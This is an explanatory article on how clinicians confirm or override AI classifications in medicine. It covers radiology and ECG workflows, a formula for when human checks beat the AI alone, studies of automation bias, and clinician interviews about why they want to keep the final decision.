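# How clinicians confirm and override AI classifications in medicine

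## What confirming or overriding a classification means

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort patient data into categories. A system may label a heart tracing (electrocardiogram) "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm, mark a chest X-ray "abnormal", or flag a patient whose records suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label a system gives a case is its *classification*. Usually a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse or other health professional, then decides whether to accept it. To *confirm* a classification is to accept it as correct, usually by an action recorded under the clinician's name. To *override* it is to reject or change it, and an override can itself be right or wrong. Some machines write a whole report, as with the electrocardiograms that physicians must sign. Doctors use the term *overreading* for their review of such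 a report before it becomes final.

### From scan to treatment

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man falls at home, hits his head and has a CT scan in an emergency department. The hospital runs a program that classifies head scans as "bleed" or "no bleed".

The program first has to receive the right images. A CT examination produces several series of slices. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, the descriptions stored with these series are often too variable or incomplete to sort them by. The societies suggest using another AI program to identify the body part and whether the patient received contrast dye. If the program analyses the wrong slices, a "no bleed" label is worthless, and a clinician can't detect the error from the label alone.

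The program then outputs its label, perhaps with a confidence score and a box around the suspicious area. *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* reports that, around the end of 2023, most of the common detection tools showed their findings in a separate window, and radiologists copied them into the report by hand.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how a radiologist checks an AI output. She compares it with the images, the patient's history, earlier scans and the known ways the software fails, and she looks harder when her own reading differs. She may accept the output, reject it or ignore it. A radiologist who never opens the window showing the output has neither confirmed nor overridden anything, yet her report may look exactly as if she had agreed.

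Under that framework, she documents a disagreement if it is clinically significant, so smaller ones can go unrecorded. Other systems write the AI's result directly into the record. In *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements*, software measured the liver and spleen on CT scans, inserted the measurements into the radiology report and sent the processed images to the hospital's archive. In the head-scan case, the emergency doctor reads the finished report and either calls a neurosurgeon or sends the man home. By then the label is a line of text in the signed report, and the doctor may not know that a program contributed to it.

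### When the clinician can act

The radiologist can form her view before she sees the label, after she sees it, or only when an alert reaches her.

The first two arrangements appear in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. A "second reader" device shows its marks after the clinician finishes an ordinary reading, while a "concurrent" device makes them available at any time during the reading. A stricter version of the first arrangement, called *independent reading first* in this report, requires the clinician to record an answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes the clinician think the case through. One recent experiment with heart sounds compared it with showing the AI's answer first.

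Triage and notification software, which the FDA puts in a separate device class, alerts clinicians to certain cases. When no alert comes, there is nothing on the screen to confirm or override, so a clinician can go along with a wrong "low risk" classification without doing anything. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on evaluating clinical decision software, proposes, on theoretical grounds, that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe, and do so more readily the more they trust the system. It calls this "AI omission trust."

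### Four outcomes

The AI's label is either right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible combinations. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on these combinations. The table shows invented numbers for each one, using 1,000 scans, of which the program labels 900 correctly.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
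|---|---|---|
| Label is right (900 scans) | 855: final answer right | 45: final answer wrong |
| Label is wrong (100 scans) | 60: final answer wrong | 40: final answer right |

Accepting a wrong label is often called "over-reliance", and rejecting a right one "under-reliance", as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Schoeffer and colleagues instead use these terms to compare the overall rate at which a person follows the AI with the AI's accuracy.

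How often a label is right depends on whether it is positive or negative, and medicine has standard measures for this. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test labels positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test labels negative. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive labels that are correct.

People readily confuse sensitivity, the share of ill people who are labelled positive, with positive predictive value, the share of positive labels that are correct. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of patients with prostate cancer, from which people may wrongly conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. The probability of cancer after a positive result also depends on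 how common the disease is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people are ill and a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It labels 90 of the 100 ill people positive, but also 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of the 1,080 positive labels, about 8%, are correct.

### When a check beats the AI alone

*Team accuracy* is the share of cases in which the final answer, after the clinician has seen the AI's, is correct. For a label with two possible values it follows from three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of right labels that the clinician accepts, and *r* the share of wrong labels that she overrides. Then:

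team accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

The first term covers correct labels that the clinician confirms. The second covers wrong labels that the clinician overrides, which produces the correct label because there are only two options.

The AI alone scores *a*, so the check improves on it only if

(1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·(1 − *s*)

In words, right overrides must outnumber wrong overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same condition.

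The invented table has *a* = 0.90, *s* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.40. Team accuracy is 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895, slightly lower than the program's accuracy alone. The clinician accepts 95% of right labels and corrects 40% of wrong ones, but right labels are nine times as common, so in 1,000 cases she introduces 45 errors and corrects 40. She would need *r* = 0.45 to match the program's accuracy.

The break-even *r* rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. With *s* still at 0.95, it is about 0.12 for an AI that is right 70% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes roughly 95.2%, even a clinician who catches every error can't break even. There is also a limit to how often she can override the AI and still beat it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when the AI is 90% accurate, a person who follows fewer than 80% of its labels can never beat it. She would be overriding more than 20% of the labels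 when only 10% are wrong, so more than half of her overrides would be of correct labels.

A single figure for *a* can mislead, though, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to each kind of label separately. The disease-screening system above is right on 90% of its 10,000 labels overall, but on only 8% of the positive ones and 99.9% of the negative ones. A clinician probably helps patients by rejecting most of its positive labels, but almost certainly adds errors by rejecting many of its negative ones.

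Clinicians who check an AI's classification for themselves often reject a correct one. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. In about 5%, they made the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion, so overriding the AI caused roughly three errors for every one it prevented.

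A rise in team accuracy is also weaker evidence of good checking than it looks. The clearest numbers come from outside medicine. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The extra information raised team accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%. But *s* rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while *r* fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People agreed with the AI more and caught fewer of its errors. Team accuracy still rose because the AI was mostly right, and accepting all of its advice would have raised accuracy further, to 75%.

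The participants were lay people pricing cars, so the effect sizes should not carry over to cardiologists. The general pattern probably carries over to some degree. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Another possible standard, besides beating the AI, is that the clinician with the AI should do no worse than the clinician without it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) offer this standard in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The same workflow can meet one standard and fail the other.

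### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but clinicians consider some worse than others. Suppose the 40 errors that the radiologist repaired were missed bleeds, and the 45 that she introduced were false alarms, each leading to a second scan. Most people would want her to keep checking, even though accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Weighting errors by the harm they cause can account for this. If each right override prevents ten times as much harm as a wrong override causes, the break-even *r* drops from 0.45 to 0.045. With the weights reversed, even catching every AI error would not make up for her wrong overrides. Whether a check is worthwhile therefore depends on the kinds of error it removes and adds, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

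The formula also assumes two possible answers. With more than two, a clinician can replace one wrong label with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which deals with departures from a majority vote, provides a way to count overrides that covers this case. It defines "rescues" as overrides that turn a wrong answer into a right one, and "regressions" as the reverse. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases, so overrides that swap one wrong answer for another don't affect it.

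In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and rejected it in the other 104, including 14 where they chose a third diagnosis. Their final answer was right in 95.9% of the cases where they switched and 31.7% of those where they did not. Overriding the AI did not necessarily cause all 71 wrong answers in the second group, because the AI may have been wrong in some of those cases too. Clinicians were much more accurate after seeing the AI's diagnosis than before, correcting 384 initial errors and changing 46 right answers to wrong ones.

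Finally, a clinician's *s* and *r* change with how the AI presents its output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in radiology, physicians followed wrong diagnoses in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases when a language model gave its standard output, and in 63.3% to 80.0% when it gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

### Trust, deference and accountability

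Suppose the radiologist in the head-scan case tells a colleague that she has a low opinion of the bleed detector. At four in the morning, with eleven scans waiting, she glances at its "no bleed" label and signs, and the man turns out to have a bleed.

Her *trust*, meaning her stated belief that the system is reliable, was low, but her *deference*, meaning her adoption of its answer, was complete. *Accountability*, the duty to answer for the decision and its result, professionally or in law, falls at least partly on her because her name is on the report. None of the three follows from the others. Schoeffer and colleagues, who call deference "reliance", argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

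*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured three physicians' trust in an AI's reasoning separately from their reliance on its answers across 315 cases. Higher trust went with more reliance, and the physicians still accepted some wrong outputs. With only three physicians, the result is at most a hint about clinicians in general.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Regulators also consider automation bias. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support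 Software* (2026) sets out which decision aids count as medical devices, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal summary, reports that the agency sees the greatest danger of over-reliance in time-sensitive situations.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

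A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias, since it is sensible to accept nearly everything from a very accurate system. Agreement on a wrong answer does not prove it either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. A comparison group helps show how often physicians would make the same error without seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), while physicians who never saw the suggestion gave it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant, and much of the apparent deference may have come from cases that were hard for both the physicians and the AI.

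## Why clinicians want to confirm or override: what they say and do

In experiments, clinicians often accept wrong AI answers, but in interviews nearly all say they want to make the final decision. They give some reasons to expect that a human check will reduce errors, and others that would justify the check even if it didn't.

### What clinicians say

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. The interviewees also chose between mock alerts that recommended changing a patient's intravenous fluid. They consistently wanted authority to override such advice. One nurse rated their trust in AI at 50% and said they still went through the reasoning themselves.

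In the survey of 57 clinicians, 79% (45) agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% (27) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take the 32-point gap to mean that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. That is plausible, but the two statements are about different things, and at least 15 clinicians agreed with both. Neither figure measures how often these clinicians would override an AI, or whether they would be right to.

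They were also less likely to trust AI when the patient was sicker. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% would trust it, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient.

*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 German physicians who care for kidney-transplant patients. The physicians had just tried an experimental system that estimates the risk of losing the new kidney within 90 days. They held the treating physician responsible for every decision, and some associated handing over responsibility with a loss of authority. Many preferred to assess the case fully themselves before consulting the system, and one explained that otherwise "one becomes so lazy in thinking".

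For *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) spoke to 12 physicians in Stockholm who read electrocardiograms daily or almost daily. All knew conventional computer readings, but none had used the newer machine-learning systems, so they were partly predicting their own reactions. They wanted AI to support physicians, not replace them. One said that AI output, like a laboratory result, should not count until a physician has weighed it against the other clinical information and signed it.

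A compulsory signature would not suit all clinicians. Perfusionists, who run the machine that replaces a patient's heart and lungs during surgery, may have no time to answer a prompt. For *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) consulted eight perfusionists about a prototype with simulated AI advice. The perfusionists welcomed a "second pair of eyes" but resisted anything that would force them to respond, and they considered the freedom to ignore the system part of being in control.

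These are small groups of volunteers, and people interested in AI or with strong opinions about it were probably more likely to take part. Eight of the 12 Stockholm physicians were referred by the first four. Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate, and only 22 of their 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the mock alerts. Samples like these can show which reasons clinicians have, but not how common each is. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) draws on a broader set of 21 qualitative studies, but these include the German interviews, and a single researcher did all the coding.

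A larger survey suggests that distrust is not the only reason clinicians want a check on AI. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* reports that, of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82.1% trusted AI recommendations at least partly and 63.7% believed that AI will always require human oversight. At least 92 of them must therefore have held both views.

### Reasons that predict fewer errors

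A check improves accuracy only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones. The best reason to expect more right ones is that the clinician knows something the AI doesn't. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians pointed out that systems lacked free-text notes, bedside observations and conversations with patients. One intensive care physician expected to find one or two pieces of data at the bedside that were better than what the algorithm had. Clinicians have less of this advantage when they don't know the patient, which is why some thought AI could be especially helpful on night shifts.

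The extra information has to be strong if the AI is accurate. Suppose again that a system chooses between two labels and is right 90% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a bedside finding justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right. A vague impression that the patient looks unwell may not be strong enough.

Experts can lose accuracy by overriding an AI when they have no information beyond the image it classified. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians saw the same still image as the AI and spent a median of three seconds on it. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, otology professors switched to the AI's answer in 65.8% of cases and senior residents in 84.0%. Without the AI, the professors were more accurate than the senior residents, at 78.7%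 to 65.0%. With it, the professors reached 89.7% and the senior residents 93.8%, while the AI alone scored 95.0%. The professors probably fell behind because they were more willing to reject the AI's answers. They might have done better if they could have examined the patient.

Clinicians also want to check AI because they know it makes mistakes. Some are easy to recognise. A clinician in one of the reviewed studies described vital signs that staff had entered wrongly, such as a temperature of 20, which would lead the AI to report a problem that did not exist. Other errors are harder to spot. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried that AI's wrong conclusions can appear very certain. One of them, a surgeon, thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. Checking an AI that makes mistakes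 is therefore useful only where clinicians can tell its errors from its correct answers.

Many disagreements between clinicians and AI involve no clear error. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* describes a randomised trial in which physicians received emails about patients whose treatment was likely to change soon, according to an AI. The physicians disagreed with the prediction in 44 of 254 survey responses. When the researchers reviewed those cases, they found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scans showed a mixed response to treatment, or progression that was equivocal or slow. In three, the patient was too ill to start a new treatment, which a treating physician may know but may not be available to the program. Physicians answered only about 12% of the emails, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

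Clinicians also reject outputs simply because they disagree with them. Parsons and colleagues found this in five of the 21 studies, where the output differed greatly from the clinician's assessment. Disagreement is poor evidence that the AI is wrong when the AI is usually more accurate than the clinician.

The German physicians were probably in that position. Their system scored 0.83 for predicting rejection of the kidney and 0.95 for predicting its failure. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of patients who have the event from those who don't. The physicians scored at most 0.64 for rejection and 0.81 for failure, and seeing the system's predictions did not improve their results. One of them said she ignored the output when she found it completely absurd.

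A clinician who can't see an AI's grounds has less to go on when deciding whether to believe it. How much clinicians say they care about this depends on how researchers ask. All of Darla and colleagues' respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but they did not have to give up anything for it. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,708 physicians in China to rank five attributes of an AI that prescribes drugs. Explainability had an average rank of 3.5, well behind expediency (1.9) and proven efficacy (2.0). Still, 47% said the AI must explain its reasoning when it disagrees with the physician.

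Some of the Stockholm physicians thought AI didn't need to be fully transparent and compared it with laboratory tests such as troponin, a marker of heart damage. Showing clinicians the grounds for a label improves accuracy only if it helps them tell wrong labels from right ones. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also made their respondents choose between their own autonomy and an AI model's clinical efficacy, and 65.8% valued their autonomy more. Taken literally, this means they would keep control even if patients did somewhat worse. Most respondents were still open to the technology, and 78.2% expected to be ready for drug-prescribing AI within five years.

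Professional autonomy is no reason to expect fewer errors, and a doctor's preference alone seems a weak justification for a check that harms patients. The justification is stronger if patients share the preference. In the focus groups of *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all participants but one felt strongly that AI should only be a tool in the hands of an experienced physician. A patient may reasonably want someone who can explain the diagnosis and discuss what to do. The German physicians considered this to be part of their job whatever the system recommended.

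They also worried that young colleagues who rely on AI would not develop their own clinical instinct. If they are right, it could be worth having trainees assess cases themselves even when this makes assessments somewhat less accurate now, because trainees may later have to work without the system or recognise that it has failed.

Clinicians also want a say because they expect to be held legally responsible for errors, whether or not a court would do so. The Stockholm physician who compared AI output to a laboratory result added that whoever signs it is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, every participant in a trial run of an interview guide opposed replacing physicians as decision-makers, and some said this was because physicians are legally accountable. It seems unfair to deny clinicians the power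 to change a result they must answer for, even if their changes do not improve accuracy on average.

But fear of liability can also discourage overrides. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey about remote emergency care, warned that physicians might avoid disagreeing with an AI and fear legal consequences if something goes wrong. Such physicians would confirm wrong labels along with right ones, so their review would attach a physician's name to the decision without making it more accurate.

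### What clinicians do with an AI's answer

Clinicians often use AI to test or support a conclusion they have already reached. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians deciding on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure more often gained confidence in an existing plan from AI information than adopted the AI's plan when they had none of their own. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, and eight saw clarifying or verifying their own analysis as a benefit of the proposed system.

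When the AI contradicts them, clinicians may check further before accepting or overriding its answer. The cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order more tests. Others said they would seek a second opinion or review the patient's wider records, and a few said they would do nothing. These checks may well improve the final answer, but a count of correct answers doesn't include the cost of the extra tests.

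Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, recorded clinicians' behaviour as well as their opinions. Their system, AICare, uses records from a series of hospital visits to estimate risk. In nephrology, this is the risk that a patient with end-stage kidney disease will die within a year, and in obstetrics, the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies.

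AICare's main display is a curve of the patient's risk over time. A list shows how much each clinical measurement contributed to the latest prediction, and selecting one adds its history to the curve. A language model writes a short summary with advice. A separate view compares the patient's values with those of other patients.

Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, including nurses and medical students. Each assessed five cases with AICare and five from a static summary of the record. About half used AICare first. The researchers deliberately included cases the model had got wrong. The table shows the averages.

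| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | Clinicians | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | 0.619 |

The clinicians were correct in 25 of 40 assessments without AICare and 29 of 40 with it, a difference chance could easily produce. The model alone was right on eight of the ten cases. The clinicians became more confident with AICare, but there is no clear evidence that they became more accurate. The added confidence might make them less likely to question a wrong prediction.

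Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings from 12 participants, nine of whom they classed as senior and three as junior. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve more often than the juniors (an average of 2.13 times against 0.60), moved more often between the patient's history and current status (1.69 against 0.40), and paged further through the list of risk factors. Seniors took longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114) and juniors took less time (75 against 111), but neither difference was statistically significant.

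The seniors tested the AI's logic against the data, which Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification". They suggest that the juniors used the display as a scaffold for their own analysis. The juniors may instead have simply checked less, and Zhu and colleagues warn of automation bias in this group. However, cursor movements are only a rough measure of thought, since a clinician can study a curve without touching it.

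Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors, but neither change was statistically significant. The grouping is also doubtful, because the paper defines juniors as having at most five years' experience and its participant list shows only one such person among these eight. The difference between seniors and juniors is best treated as a hypothesis.

In the interviews, one physician said that the AI's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone had widened her thinking, since she usually looked at other values. She would consult the literature about such a difference. Another physician lost trust in the system because its written summary flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. A resident mentioned signs that the system could not record, such as subtle changes in a patient's mental state or swelling.

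### What clinicians want from the interface

Clinicians' requests fall into a few groups:

- They want to see which inputs drove a prediction, especially those that they can change through treatment. A patient's age may matter greatly to the prediction but gives them nothing to act on. The perfusionists preferred a decision tree to a table of probabilities or a description of how the case would have to differ for another action to be right.
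- They want to adjust the inputs. Some of the German physicians asked for a way to influence which measurements enter the analysis. This could let a clinician exclude a faulty reading, but it could also let her remove evidence until the system agrees with her.
- They want to adjust the thresholds for alerts. An anaesthetist in one of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed explained the trade-off: a low threshold produces so many alerts that staff ignore them, while a high one gives warnings too late to prevent harm. The perfusionists wanted adjustable settings because practice differs between hospitals.
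- They want a way to disagree. The perfusionists asked for options to dismiss a suggestion, send it for manual review or give feedback on it. The wording needs care, as the first prototype's "reject action" and "different action" options confused them.
- They want the software to wait for their decision. Ten of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred an alert with "accept" and "reject" buttons to one announcing that the software had already changed the order, which they would then have to cancel.

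The Emory alerts differed in several features, so we can't tell from the interviewees' choices which feature mattered. Darla and colleagues also warn of a "preference-effectiveness paradox", in which the designs clinicians like are not the ones that work best. A busy clinician can easily miss an optional alert.

Eight of the 11 interviewees also preferred an alert that did not mention AI. That preference conflicts with their wish to check the advice, because a clinician who doesn't know a recommendation comes from an AI has no reason to look for the errors AI tends to make.

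## Electrocardiograms: machine readings that physicians must sign

The Stockholm physician wanted AI output to count only after a physician signed it, which makers of older electrocardiogram (ECG) software already require. Computers have read ECGs since the late 1950s, and physicians' review of those readings is probably medicine's oldest routine for confirming a machine's classification. An ECG machine records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds, and draws it as 12 curves called leads. A program measures the curves, applies rules to the measurements and prints statements such as "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarct" (heart attack damage to the heart's lower wall).

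One such program, 12SL, has been on sale since 1980, and since 1982 it has run inside machines that print a reading at the bedside within ten seconds. The intended use that its maker registered with the FDA allows the physician to confirm, edit or delete the reading. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2015) warns that a qualified physician must review every analysis, because the program does not have the whole clinical picture. The guide cites a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks, of whom 30,759 (about 8%) had a normal first ECG in the emergency department. Relying on a "normal ECG" label could be dangerous for those patients even if the program had read the tracing correctly.

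### From "unconfirmed" to final

A machine reading is *unconfirmed* until a physician reviews it. How clearly the printout shows this depends on the hospital's settings. *Unconfirmed Reports*, a page from the manual of a GE electrocardiograph, describes two options. With one, the printout is marked "Unconfirmed" before the review and "Confirmed" afterward. With the other, it shows nothing before the review and the reviewer's name afterward, so a doctor in a hurry has to notice the missing name to know that the reading is unconfirmed.

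*ECG MUSE Procedure* (2007), the instructions for laboratory staff at HealthPartners clinics in the United States, sets out the steps between the two labels:

1. The ECG machine sends the tracing and its reading to a central store called MUSE. An unconfirmed copy appears in the patient's electronic chart.
2. Staff give a paper copy to the physician or other provider, who either agrees with the reading or writes changes on it, then signs it and returns it to the laboratory.
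3. A laboratory worker types any changes into MUSE, where the machine's original statements have a grey background and added free text has a different one. The worker can also restore the original reading, which deletes the edits.
4. The worker presses "confirm", and the final report overwrites the unconfirmed one in the chart.

The person who presses the button therefore didn't judge the tracing. A colleague who opens the chart later finds a single report and probably can't tell whether the physician changed anything. But if someone typed the patient's details into the machine without a valid order number, the unconfirmed report stays in the chart permanently, alongside the confirmed one. If the physician changed the diagnosis, the chart holds two contradictory readings of the same tracing. Once a week, staff check for unsigned tracings and hand out new copies of those that have waited longer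 than a week.

Other hospitals have physicians review ECGs on screen. Niagara Health's *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing* describes a viewer whose interpretation box already contains the machine's reading when the physician opens it, along with any preliminary reading from the emergency physician. The line below shows "Unconfirmed Report", or the name of whoever entered the preliminary reading. The physician can compare the tracing with the patient's earlier ones, measure it with on-screen calipers and edit the text. "Save & Close" keeps the reading open, while "Sign & Close" makes it final, and a history tab lists each save and signature.

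The physician sees the machine's reading before forming her own, the reverse of a workflow in which she reads the ECG independently first. Her signature can't show how carefully she looked at the ECG. It also has other functions, such as billing. Under Northern Light Health's *ECG Management Cardiologist Workflow*, signing an ECG automatically charges the professional fee.

### Treatment before the signature

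A patient with chest pain can't wait for a cardiologist to confirm the machine's reading. In the emergency department described in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, staff immediately showed each triage ECG to an emergency physician, and a cardiologist separately entered the final interpretation in the record. Early treatment in such a department depends on the emergency physician's judgement and the machine's reading. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* adds that central reading by cardiologists often delays the confirmed report. Less experienced physicians, who rely more on the machine's text, are also reading a growing share of ECGs.

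Ambulance crews have even less support. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ambulance ECGs, half of them from patients with a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. The computer program reading them identified 58 of the 100 heart attacks and raised no false alarms among the other 100 patients. For the patients it missed, one of the most common statements it printed was "abnormal ECG unconfirmed". A crew reading that learns that something may be wrong, but not that the patient needs a hospital that can reopen the artery.

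A wrong machine reading can change how a physician treats a patient even when it doesn't change her interpretation of the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) heard a short case, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. A false machine reading made no difference to their interpretations, but the share who recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, rose from 10% to 30%.

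The final signed reading may not be the most reliable one, either. *ECG Computer interpretation errors*, a teaching page from Emergency Medicine Cases, advises doctors to be sceptical of it because cardiologists who overread an ECG without being involved in the patient's care are more likely to accept the machine's interpretation, which makes them less accurate. These cardiologists know more about ECGs than most emergency physicians do, but they haven't seen the patient, so they lack the information that best justifies an override.

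### What physicians change

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 12SL's readings of 159,630 tracings from 2011 to 2023 with the final reports by 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The physicians changed the text of 31.3% of the reports.

The rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, but not steadily. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of tracings read by the program's two newest versions.

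| Years | Tracings | Reports changed | Read by version 22 or 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | under 1% |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 44% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 88% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 72% |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 79% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | over 99% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | over 99% |

Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the decline. It probably explains some of it, but physicians changed reports most often in 2015–16, when version 22 was already reading 88% of the tracings. A few years later, the new software was reading a similar share, yet the rate of changes was less than half as high. Something else must have affected the rate, perhaps a change in who read the tracings or in how reports were expected to be worded. Chiu and colleagues could not account for staff turnover or changing practice.

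Physicians deleted "inferior infarct" most often, from 1,925 reports, followed by "anterior infarct" (damage to the front wall), from 1,371. The paper's counts show that these were 32.0% and 44.6% of the machine reports containing each term among the 49,889 that physicians changed in some way. The deletion rates across all reports are lower, because unchanged reports kept all their terms.

The most common addition was "prolonged QT interval", a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to dangerous rhythms. Physicians added it to 2,565 reports. They also added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826, and the number of changed reports with that term rose from 446 to 2,036. The program apparently failed to mention many pacemakers. When it did mention them, physicians often disagreed, deleting "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3% of the changed reports that contained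 it.

Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The rate was highest in the middle group, although Chiu and colleagues describe an increasing trend. Since eight physicians read about half of the tracings in the study, one or two people's habits could account for much of the difference. The paper's counts imply that physicians changed reports at similar rates outside normal working hours (32%) and within them (30%).

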